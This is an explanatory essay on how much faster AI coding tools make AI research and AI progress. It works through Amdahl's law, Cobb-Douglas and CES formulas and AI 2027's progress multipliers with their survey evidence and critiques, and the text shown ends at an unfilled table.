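# How much faster coding speeds up AI research

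## Coding speed, research speed and AI progress: definitions and arithmetic

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work companies do to make their AI systems more capable: finding better training methods, preparing better data and training larger models. Much of that work is writing code, and AI systems now write a large part of the code. AI therefore speeds up its own improvement to some degree, but it is hard to determine by how much.

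If AI help lets a company's engineers write and debug code four times as fast as they could alone, AI will improve less than four times as fast as a result, and probably a good deal less. Coding is only part of what research staff do. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, and faster coding does not supply more of it. And some of the improvement in AI comes from training on more chips for longer, which would go ahead at about the same pace without faster coding. Forecasters who put a number on the result adjust for each of these facts, usually with one line of arithmetic apiece, but they disagree about which formula to use and which shares to put into it.

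### The research loop

In AI research, a researcher chooses an experiment, someone codes it, the company's chips run it, and the researcher interprets the result, which informs the next choice. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) sort these steps into two activities in *Takeoff Forecast*, which is part of AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. Experiment selection means having ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply, while experiment implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes much the same cycle, from research question through design and implementation to testing and refinement.

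Kokotajlo and Lifland also sketch a typical month. One big training run uses most of the chips. Several teams share the rest, and each team trains one small model a week. Between those runs, the team's members do miniature runs to test and debug their code. An idea that works in miniature gets a small-scale test, ideas that pass get larger tests, and a few end up in the big run. When one team stops to write code or study its results, another team's experiment uses the chips.

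Faster coding directly shortens the part of this loop spent writing experiments and debugging between runs. It also speeds up the plotting and data analysis involved in interpreting results, but not the judgement. A five-day training run still takes five days however quickly someone wrote the script, although an engineer with spare time can make the script more efficient. Choosing what to try next takes about as long as before. And because the chips were already busy, a company that can write four times as many experiments cannot necessarily run four times as many.

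Real research also involves more kinds of work than a four-step loop shows. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay replying to the forecast, adds collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, safety testing and informal "vibe checks" of how a model behaves. These tasks range from mostly coding to almost none, so any single figure for "the share of research that is coding" is an average over all of them.

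### Four quantities that go by the same name

People who talk about AI making researchers "more productive" may have any of four quantities in mind.

The *coding speedup* is how many times faster coding and research engineering get done with AI than without it. The *labour speedup* is the same measure for all the human work in AI research, including reading, meetings and thinking as well as coding.

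The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster software progress is with AI help than without it. Software progress means improvement in the algorithms, data and training methods that turn a given amount of computing power into capability, so the multiplier measures results rather than work done. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research and one that is not allowed to. Neither is allowed to scale up its computing power much. If the second company needs three weeks to match what the first achieves in one, the multiplier is 3.

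The *overall speedup* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve when we also count growth in training compute, which faster coding does not accelerate.

For a company whose AI tools help mainly with code, the speedup shrinks at each step from coding to overall progress. A fourfold speedup is unremarkable for some kinds of coding but would be astonishing for overall progress, so readers learn very little from a speedup figure unless they know what was sped up.

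The labour speedup, "all the human work, X times faster", can mean two things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines each by a trade in which a company gives up AI assistance. The serial speedup is the X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping AI assistance and having every employee work X times as fast, at everything, without tiring. The parallel speedup is the X at which it would be indifferent between keeping AI assistance and having X times as many employees, where the newcomers have the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company as existing staff.

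A parallel speedup of 4 is worth much less than a serial speedup of 4. Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a research team with twice the people gains almost nothing by making the same discovery twice. The extra people have to do something different, and much research cannot start until earlier research has finished. One researcher working four times as fast avoids this problem because each result arrives in time to inform the next step.

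In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with fewer researchers and much less working time than today's, but the same total computing power. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make far more. The inference assumes that slowing researchers down and speeding them up have roughly symmetrical effects on progress. Someone who thinks current staff already make nearly all the progress the available chips allow could agree that the slow company would make far less progress but doubt that the fast one would make far more.

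AI coding tools provide both serial and parallel gains. An agent that finishes a four-hour task in one hour provides a serial gain. Four agents that each spend four hours on a separate task provide a parallel gain, whose value depends on whether the engineer had four separate tasks worth doing. Most of the formulas below assume serial gains, so using a parallel figure in them overstates the result.

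Two other measures are not labour speedups in either sense. One is the time the company would need to redo last week's work without AI, compared with the week it actually took. The other is the fraction of work that AI does, such as the fraction of lines it writes. AI doing 90% of the work doesn't necessarily make people ten times as fast, because besides doing the remaining tenth, they spend time learning enough about a task to hand it over and checking what comes back. Redwood Research thinks that, on some readings, AI doing 90% of the work is "way less useful" than a tenfold serial speedup, and finds it hard to convert such fractions into speedups at all.

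### From coding to all research labour

The simplest way to get from a coding speedup to a labour speedup is Amdahl's law. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it fits any job in which one part gets faster and the rest does not. If the fast part used to take up a share p of the time and now goes s times faster, the whole job goes faster by

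S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and becomes four times as fast. In a project that used to take ten hours, the four hours of coding now take one, and the other six hours are unchanged. The project now takes seven hours, a speedup of 10/7, or about 1.43. Even if coding were instantaneous, the project would still take six hours, so the speedup can't exceed 10/6, or about 1.67.

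The 40% is only an illustration. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses 50% in a July 2026 note. He says this is roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and that he is quite unsure of it. At 50%, a fourfold coding speedup makes research 1.6 times as fast, with a ceiling of 2 however fast coding becomes.

Amdahl's law applies when every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Often it doesn't. A researcher who cannot decide between three designs can think for a day, or, if code is cheap, build all three and see which works. Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly stand in for each other in this way, the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. Using coding's 40% share as its power, and leaving the other work unchanged, the speedup is

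S = s^p,

which for the same inputs is 4 to the power 0.4, or 1.74. Each further doubling of coding speed multiplies the total by 1.32, without end. The two formulas part company as coding gets faster, here with coding at 40% of the work throughout:

| Coding speedup | Amdahl's law | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 6.31 |

At a coding speedup of 2, with AI as a helpful assistant, the choice of formula hardly matters, and an error in the 40% would matter more. The choice makes a very large difference at a speedup of 100, so it becomes the main question once AI can do all the coding.

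Both formulas belong to one family, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which has an extra parameter, rho, for how easily the inputs replace each other:

S = (p × s^rho + (1 − p))^(1/rho).

Setting rho to −1 gives (0.4/4 + 0.6)^(−1), or 1/0.7, the same result as Amdahl's law. As rho approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. At rho = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, and the speedup is a weighted average, 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 = 2.2. Any negative rho caps the speedup, and the cap falls as rho gets more negative. With coding at 40%, the cap is 2.78 at rho = −0.5, 1.67 at −1 and 1.29 at −2. A forecaster who picks a negative rho therefore assumes, before looking at any data on coding speed, that faster coding alone can speed up research only by a limited amount.

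There is a trap here for anyone comparing published numbers. The formula above holds the amount of non-coding work fixed, so it describes staff who carry on dividing their time as before. Kwa's version lets them move hours from coding, which has become cheap, to whatever is holding them up. He writes the parameter as sigma, the elasticity of substitution, where sigma = 1/(1 − rho), and his speedup is

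U = (p × s^(sigma − 1) + (1 − p))^(1/(sigma − 1)).

If coding starts at 40% of working hours and becomes four times as fast, rho = −1 (sigma = 0.5) now gives a speedup of 1.56 instead of 1.43, because coding's share of hours drops to 25% and the freed time goes to the other work, which is the bottleneck. This version reduces to Amdahl's formula only at sigma = 0, where more coding is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa. The two versions agree in the Cobb-Douglas case, but otherwise the same value of rho gives a different speedup in each.

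Kwa's version also suggests a way to test which formula is closer to the truth, using data on how people spend their time and how much code they produce. If Amdahl's law held strictly in the 40% example, coding would shrink to a seventh of the working week and the company would produce only 1.43 times as much code as before, because it would need no more. Under Cobb-Douglas, coding would still take 40% of the week and code output would quadruple. Kwa applies this test to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. With coding at half the job, a strict Amdahl's law would allow code output to double at most, so Kwa rules it out. That is a fair inference if a line of code is worth about as much as it used to be. Kwa lists reasons to doubt this, including that AI writes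 longer code for the same function and that people now generate code they barely need. He also notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusions.

### When faster tools change the work

Code that nobody would have written before is one example of a wider problem with fixed shares. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three physics programs that Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran on a machine with 1,024 processors. Only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work was serial, meaning that extra processors could not speed it up. Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to roughly 110 to 200 times with those shares, but the group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

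Gustafson's explanation was that people use a bigger computer to run bigger problems, not to run the same problem faster. They pick a finer grid or simulate more time steps until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the problem, while serial work such as loading the program stays the same size. If s′ and p′ are the shares of time that the serial and parallel parts take *on the new machine* with N processors, the same job on a single processor would take s′ + p′ × N times as long. This ratio is the speedup, and it grows without limit as N increases.

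Engineers with faster tools similarly use the time they save to attempt work that used to be too much trouble. If they still spend 40% of their hours coding and get four times as much done in each of those hours, Gustafson's formula gives an overall speedup of 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, compared with 1.43 from Amdahl's formula.

The two laws are consistent with each other. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* takes a job that spends 60% of its time on serial work when it runs on ten processors. Putting 60% into both formulas gives a speedup of 1.6 from Amdahl and 4.6 from Gustafson. But Amdahl's formula needs the serial share on one processor, where the job would take 4.6 units of time and the serial part 0.6 of them, or 13%. With 13%, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. The engineers' two figures differ because they describe different mixes of work. Amdahl's 1.43 is how much faster the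 engineers get through their old mix of tasks. Gustafson's 2.2 is how many times as long their new mix would have taken by hand, with coding taking up 73% of those hours.

The 2.2 figure is too high because nobody would have chosen this week's mix of work without AI. In 2.2 weeks of work without AI, the team could have produced this week's output, but it could also have produced something it wanted more. The 1.43 figure is too low because the team could have kept its old mix when it got AI, but preferred the new one. So if people choose their work sensibly, the true labour speedup in this example is between 1.43 and 2.2, and the Cobb-Douglas figure of 1.74 is within that range.

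The gap can be much wider. An engineer might spend four days of the week on ordinary work and one day getting an AI agent to build a dashboard that would have taken ten days by hand. Redoing the week without AI would take fourteen days instead of five, a speedup of 2.8. But if the dashboard is worth about as much to the team as two days of ordinary work, the engineer has produced six days' worth of value in five, a speedup of 1.2. The speedup in value is the one that matters for research progress. Kwa reports projects of this kind at METR, including a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of one project's statistics for a single check. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated the two effects by asking workers about "value" as well as "speed", and defined value by what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

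AI 2027 gives a different answer to Amdahl's law, one that *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes and disputes. In its example, an AI is no help in implementing experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but is superb at choosing them. Amdahl's law would cap the gain at a factor of 2. Yet if the AI picks experiments that teach researchers far more, progress could more than double with the same amount of implementation. This is a valid point, because a share of time does not measure improvements in quality. The essay objects that research consists of many different activities whose effects do not simply multiply, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill which AI will probably acquire long after coding. Its author later conceded in the comments that the Amdahl argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of AI 2027's milestones, but the point about the order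 of skills still holds, and it is the one that matters for coding. An AI that only makes coding faster leaves people to choose the experiments, and helps them choose better only through what they learn by trying more of them.

### From research labour to AI progress

The two inputs to software progress are labour and experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. The same family of formulas can combine them, with experiment compute taking the place of the work that does not speed up. Redwood Research offers a simple check on any such formula. If staff worked X times faster *and* had X times the experiment compute, research should go X times faster, because this amounts to the same company running at a higher speed. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the exponents on labour and compute must therefore add up to one. The check does not determine how to divide that total between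 them, or whether Cobb-Douglas is right at all for an input as scarce as chips. The formula also gives the speed of research only at one moment, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find as research advances.

As an illustration, if labour and compute have equal weight, the labour speedup of 1.74 from Cobb-Douglas becomes a progress multiplier of 1.32. Using Amdahl's formula at both steps gives a labour speedup of 1.43 and a progress multiplier of 1.18.

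The last step brings in the growth of training runs. Let w be the share of AI progress that comes from better software at the normal pace, with no help from AI. If AI multiplies the speed of software progress by m and leaves the growth of training compute alone, then

overall speedup = w × m + (1 − w).

This differs from Amdahl's law, in which the parts of a job happen one after another and the slow part limits the overall speedup. Here the contributions of better algorithms and growing compute add up, because a better algorithm improves a model whether or not the next training run is also bigger. The overall speedup therefore has no ceiling, and a large enough multiplier makes the contribution of growing compute trivial. When the multiplier is near 1, the contribution of growing compute mainly dilutes the speedup.

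Forecasters do not agree on w. One rough split credits two fifths of recent progress to higher spending on training runs, one fifth to hardware that gives more computing power per dollar, and two fifths to algorithms, which makes w 0.4. Redwood Research puts algorithms at about two thirds. In the opening example, where coding became four times as fast, the overall speedup comes out as follows:

| Formula for both research steps | Progress multiplier | Overall, w = 0.4 | Overall, w = 2/3 |
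|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.21 |

A year's worth of AI progress takes about ten months at the top of that range and a little over eleven at the bottom. Some forecasters give coding or labour more weight and get larger figures, but the weights would have to be very different for the result to be near four. Doubling the overall pace would require a progress multiplier of 2.5 if w is two thirds, or 3.5 if w is 0.4.

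The share w also depends on how fast computing power is growing. It describes a period in which companies have been adding computing power very quickly; Kwa estimates that it currently triples every year. If that growth slowed, overall AI progress would slow too, and software would account for a larger share of it. If computing power stopped growing, w would be 1 and the overall speedup would equal the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast assumes no increase in training compute, so their figures are progress multipliers. With compute still growing and w at two thirds, a progress multiplier of 3 would make AI improve only 2.3 times as fast.

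## AI 2027: why automated coding was put at a fivefold speedup

AI 2027 estimates the progress multiplier for an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that such an AI would make coding about 100 times as fast, and conclude that software progress would run about 5 times as fast. Both numbers are guesses, because no such AI existed when they wrote in April 2025. But they break the fivefold estimate into parts, so readers can redo the calculation and see which parts matter most.

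### What the multiplier counts

The multiplier is the number of weeks that a company without AI would need to match one week's algorithmic progress at a company with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland set several conditions to keep the comparison fair. The company without AI can't get help from any AI newer than 2024, but it can experiment on newer models and use them for fixed jobs in training, such as generating synthetic data. Neither company can enlarge its biggest training run by more than about 1%, so that gains from a bigger run aren't counted as algorithmic progress. Both have the staff that the leading company would have if past hiring trends continued. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by firing people whose work AI had taken over, because the version of the company without AI would then be weaker.

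The two companies also start from the same state of knowledge. A multiplier of 5 means progress five times as fast as people would make from that point, which may be much less than five times the pace of 2025 if the easy discoveries are gone. As an extreme case, Lifland says in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, that an AI with a multiplier of a million would still make very little progress close to the limits of what algorithms can achieve.

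The forecast has four milestones, each with its own multiplier:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Median years to the next milestone with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding, much faster and in many copies | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, much faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 |
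| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best people | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best people | 2,000 | |

Calendar time is the number of years people alone would need, divided by the multiplier. If people alone would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, the same work takes just under ten months at a constant multiplier of 5, and about two months at 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation raises the multiplier gradually from 5 to 25, and the median result is 0.3 years. If the multiplier started at 2 instead of 5, the company's initial pace would be slow enough that the four years of work would take two years at that rate.

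### From 100 times to 5 times

To reach the superhuman coder milestone, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a coding speedup of 30 and raise it to 100 to account for the extra copies and for every copy being as good as the best engineer. Multiplying speed by the number of copies would give 900, so they give the extra copies only modest credit.

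With coding that fast, a research project consists almost entirely of waiting for experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to run next. Under Amdahl's law, research could then go five times as fast only if coding used to take up 81% of research time, which is far more than the 50% that Kwa uses. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5 by another route. They expect a company with almost free engineering to use it to get more out of its chips, and they list four ways of doing so and one drawback:

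| Factor | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | | 5.8 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the low end times the high end, and it is the natural choice for quantities that are multiplied together. The product matches the 5.8 that Kokotajlo and Lifland report from their model.

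Flexible prioritisation contributes the most. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, say 20% each for five teams, even though some projects matter more than others. Giving the best team all the chips would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because there would be little important work to run on them while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the team can launch its next experiment soon after the last one finishes, so five times the chips could make it about five times as fast.

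The other four teams have to stop while this happens, so the company gains only if the favoured project is worth more than the average one. If it is worth twice as much per unit of computing power, the company makes progress twice as fast. The range of 1.5 to 3 therefore depends largely on how much a company's projects differ in value, and Kokotajlo and Lifland offer no data on that. It also assumes that the team can make good use of five times the chips, either by running each experiment faster or by running more at once, and that the time people spend thinking about results doesn't limit the pace.

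Engineers can save computing power by redesigning experiments to use smaller models, though some research loses most of its value at that scale. The company can also put more effort into work that needs few chips, such as building elaborate scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

Experiments waste computing power because of bugs and inattention. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Superhuman coders could check each experiment for bugs beforehand, monitor it, stop it once the answer is clear and write code that keeps the chips busier. A factor of 1.55 means that better engineering could save about 35% of the computing power that experiments now use.

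More elaborate experiments yield more information per run, for example by testing several variables at once or ruling out more alternative explanations. But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, while a stuck human engineer can ask a colleague with a different background. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this might reduce the gain by up to a fifth.

Every gain on this list gets more research from the same chips. The fivefold estimate therefore depends mostly on how far engineering can make up for scarce experiment compute, and very little on whether coding goes 100 or 300 times as fast.

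Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 for the product of the five factors. This is much narrower than the 1.9 to 18 found by multiplying the five low ends and the five high ends, because errors partly cancel if the factors vary independently. Treating each range as a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, and the five factors as independent, reproduces 3.4 to 10. But independence is doubtful, because someone who is too optimistic about how much compute good engineers can save is probably too optimistic about all four gains. If the errors moved together completely, the interval would be 1.9 to 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their real uncertainty is wider than the model's.

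The gains may also overlap. Stopping failed experiments early saves less if the experiments are already small, but multiplying the factors counts each saving in full.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make some informal adjustments before settling on a fivefold speedup. A superhuman coder could also build richer training environments, which would improve models directly. It would probably help a little with choosing experiments too, which isn't on the list. Research taste is the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. In *Timelines Forecast*, the part of AI 2027 that estimates when superhuman coders will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expect the first one to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company. However, the speedup could be smaller if thinking and planning become the bottleneck sooner than assumed in the list.

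A power law that turns 100 into 5 has an exponent of 0.35. The Cobb-Douglas illustration in the previous section, where coding was 40% of research labour and labour had half the weight in software progress, has an exponent of 0.2, which would turn 100 into 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 5 is twice as large.

### The same method at the next milestone

Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar list for the superhuman AI researcher, which chooses and interprets experiments as well as coding them. They started from the coder's multiplier and applied seven more factors. Flexible prioritisation, debugging experiment designs, and running smaller experiments each multiply the speedup by 1.5 to 3, and running even fancier experiments multiplies it by 1.1 to 1.5. Research taste improves by a factor of 2 to 8 because so many copies can think about each decision, and by another 1.5 to 5 because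 each copy is so capable. Shared blind spots reduce the speedup more than they did for the coder, with a factor of 0.3 to 1.

The midpoints of these seven factors multiply to about 74. Multiplying that by the coder's speedup of 5 gives about 370, or about 430 with the unrounded 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland report 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900, but reject it because it "feels too high". They use 25 instead, drawing on two survey-based estimates of 26 and 24.

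Kokotajlo and Lifland mention this as a reason to lower the coder's figure, but it supports a larger reduction than the one they made, from 5.8 to 5. On a logarithmic scale, 25 is a little over half of the way from 1 to 417, and going the same fraction of the way from 1 to 5.8 gives 2.6.

Research taste, which the coder's list doesn't include, can't explain all of the excess. The two taste factors multiply to about 11, and dividing the 417 by that leaves 38, which is still more than AI 2027's final estimate of 25 with better taste included. At least some of the excess must therefore come from the remaining factors, which are similar to those behind the coder's 5.

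### What the surveys add

Kokotajlo and Lifland get 26 by imagining the change in steps. First, everyone at the company works 30 times as fast with the same chips, so they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each day of work they experience. The gain then depends on how much research slows down when computing power is scarce, and researchers can at least give an opinion about that.

In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 0.6 times the current speed, and answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the median to 0.4 for researchers at leading AI companies, whose work needs more chips. They then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the computing power and got 0.22 times the current speed. On that estimate, staff who work 30 times as fast would speed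 up research about sevenfold (30 × 0.22).

That extension contains a small error. The stated formula is a constant power law, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), which gives 0.26, not 0.22. With 26%, the multiplier for this step is closer to 8 than to 7, and the final 26 becomes about 29.

The choice of 0.4 matters far more. In Cobb-Douglas terms, it gives experiment compute an exponent of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. The multiplier from the faster staff would have been 14 with the poll's actual median of 0.6, and less than 3 with its lowest answer, 0.2.

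The researchers on Slack also gave a median estimate that ten times as much computing power would make them only 1.18 times as fast. A Twitter poll of 185 people put the median between 1.2 and 2, towards the high end. Under a constant power law, anyone who slows to 0.6 times their normal speed with a tenth of the chips should speed up to 1.67 times with ten times as many. The Slack answers don't fit that pattern, and suggest that computing power matters more when there is less of it. A company whose staff work 30 times as fast has very little computing power per day of work, which is some reason to prefer 22%, or even less, to the 26% that the formula gives.

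The remaining steps raise the multiplier from 7 to 26. Having thirty times as many workers multiplies progress by 3, which the two forecasters estimated by brainstorming what the extra workers could do. Making everyone as good as the company's best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5, and shared blind spots then cut the result roughly in half.

The 2.5 comes from another small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone is as good as the best employee and one where everyone is as good as the median. The median of the eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4. Since a real company already has some of its best people, they counted half of the effect on a logarithmic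 scale, which gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

The other estimate, 24, is adapted from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies and uses the same factor of 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so well, but the agreement is less impressive because both methods use that factor.

The eight answers also support the higher multipliers. For research taste without engineering skill, the median was 3.25. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such steps above the superhuman one, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8, again a rough judgement, gives 2,000.

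Kokotajlo and Lifland used none of these surveys to set the coder's speedup at 5, but the surveys allow a rough check on it. Suppose labour has an exponent of 0.6, as the 0.4 above implies. If coding is half of research labour and Cobb-Douglas applies, making coding 100 times as fast makes labour 10 times as fast and software progress 10^0.6, or about 4, times as fast. If coding is 40% of labour, the multiplier is about 3, and coding would have to be 58% of labour for it to reach 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own assumption about computing power therefore suggests a speedup somewhat below 5, though that assumption comes from a poll of six people and a guess about how unrepresentative they were.

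### Multipliers between the present and the superhuman coder

The forecast also needs multipliers for the years before a superhuman coder exists. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland described a late 2024 survey on the starting multiplier. Four researchers at leading AI companies estimated it at about 1.1 to 1.2, with a median of 1.15, compared with having no AI newer than 2022. Lifland's own best guess in spring 2025 was about 1.1.

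Lifland and Jurkovic used ranges around that level. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. He expected a gain of 5 to 60% over the 2024 pace once AI agents could match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that take a person about eight hours. Lifland roughly agreed. In one of their examples, a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15%, after allowing for limited computing power. That is a smaller speedup than the method behind the figure of 26 would give, since an exponent of 0.6 on labour turns the same productivity gain into 28%.

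Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5.5 times as fast, with an 80% interval of 2 to 20. Lifland estimated 8.5 times, with an interval of 2.5 to 40. His estimate is well above the 5 in the forecast he wrote with Kokotajlo, who set more of that forecast's numbers than Lifland did.

To fill in the values between, Lifland and Jurkovic meant the gain over 1 to grow exponentially with the share of the work completed:

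multiplier = 1 + a × (b/a)^f

Here a is the starting multiplier minus 1, b is the final multiplier minus 1, and f is the share of the way from the starting point to the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic measure that distance in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, it is 1.29 a quarter of the way along, 1.87 at the halfway point and 3.55 at three quarters, so most of the speedup comes late. The original code contained an error that made the intermediate values too high. They assume that algorithms account for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half. The multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point therefore means an overall speedup of about 1.4.

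In the scenario itself, as Lifland recalls it on AXRP, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026.

This schedule depends on how much of the distance AI has covered, so someone who knows only that a company's engineers now code four times as fast cannot look up the matching multiplier. Applying the exponent of 0.35 from the previous calculation would give 1.6, but the listed factors don't justify using it at such a low speed. Flexible prioritisation, the largest factor, works because coding takes almost no time. At four times the speed, the chips still go without important work for long stretches, even when one team gets them all.

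### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* disputes the forecast's whole series of speedup multipliers. By the median estimates, people working without AI would need well over a century to make the progress that AI makes in about a year in the forecast. The essay argues that this is possible only if AI speeds up nearly every part of the work. Its author gave an example in the comments. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no help with ten of them. Then at least 1% of the work still goes at human speed, so overall progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

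Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the milestone definitions exclude this case. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it can outdo people at whatever task would otherwise hold up research, so its weakest important skill determines when it reaches the milestone. All of these AIs also work 30 times as fast as people, so if they were merely as good as people at the ten awkward activities, the limit in the example would rise from 100 to 3,000.

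The follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, accepts this and instead allows for a longer wait before the early milestones, because a milestone that requires competence at everything is harder to reach. This moved the disagreement from the size of the multipliers to the time between milestones. Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the estimates of how long people alone would take were somewhat too long. These errors partly cancel because the time estimates are divided by the multipliers.

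This defence is much weaker for the superhuman coder, whose definition covers every engineering task but not the choice or interpretation of experiments. Greenblatt granted that the objection about uneven skills applies at this milestone, though he doubted that it would change the forecast's final result much. He may be right about the date of superintelligence, since the coder's multiplier applies only to the first stage, but the objection still matters for estimating how much coding speeds up research, because that estimate depends on the coder's multiplier.

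The two sides also had different work in mind. The essay raised the concern that some work outside the experiment loop, such as data collection, would resist automation. Lifland answered that the multiplier is meant to cover everything researchers and engineers do to make AI better at AI research, but that he would treat data collection separately. A company could therefore have a multiplier of 5 and still have to wait for human experts to supply data for its next model.

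Greenblatt thought the argument should have been about computing power. He compared AI research with pure mathematics, assuming for simplicity that mathematics needs no computers. He expected that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, would advance mathematics more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematical research also consists of many different activities, so variety alone cannot prevent a large speedup. The obvious difference is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas.

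His case that AI could get around this limit relies on AI having better taste. He guessed that the median employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times less effectively than the best one, and thought it reasonable to extrapolate another hundredfold improvement beyond the best. An AI that only codes does not bring that improvement, as Lifland also points out on AXRP.

The critic's later essay, Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, argues that automating even 80% of engineers' work would require much broader skills than AI had in 2025, and still wouldn't produce the automated coder's fivefold speedup, because progress also needs chips and data. A speedup that large would require automating far more than 80% of AI research, or some other advantage, such as better judgment about which experiments to run.

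That arithmetic is correct, and it would refute anyone who got to 5 by adding up the hours that AI saves. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation depends on the "other advantage", which is engineering that makes each chip more productive. The essay describes several of the same savings when it explains how superintelligent AI might speed up research 2,500 times, but it does not consider how much they would help a company with only a superhuman coder. If they would not help at all, Amdahl's law limits the multiplier to at most 2 when coding is half of the work. To get from 2 to 5, the company would need automated engineering to produce about two and a half times as much research from the same chips.

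## Ryan Greenblatt's formula for turning engineering speed into AI progress

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt worked out how much faster AI would improve if AI tools made research engineers two or four times as fast. His calculation has three steps, each with one constant, and is probably the shortest one that goes from engineering speed to overall AI progress.

Greenblatt was answering an argument he had heard mostly from employees of AI companies. They said AI would soon do engineering tasks that take a person a full working day, and would then speed up AI research so much that very capable systems would follow within a few years. Greenblatt agreed that AI would probably be able to do day-long tasks soon, but he gave only a 15% chance that AI of that kind would more than double the pace of AI progress.

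### Three steps and three constants

The calculation starts from an engineering speedup, which is a serial speedup for research engineering alone. That work includes software design and meetings as well as coding, as Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post of November 2025, and AI need not speed up every part of it. The steps are then:

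labour speedup = (engineering speedup)^0.7

progress multiplier = (labour speedup)^0.6

overall speedup = w × (progress multiplier) + (1 − w)

Here w is again the share of AI progress that comes from better software. Greenblatt put it at 0.65 at most, with 0.55 as his best guess. The formula gives:

| Engineering speedup | Labour speedup | Progress multiplier | Overall, w = 0.65 | Overall, w = 0.55 |
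|---|---|---|---|---|
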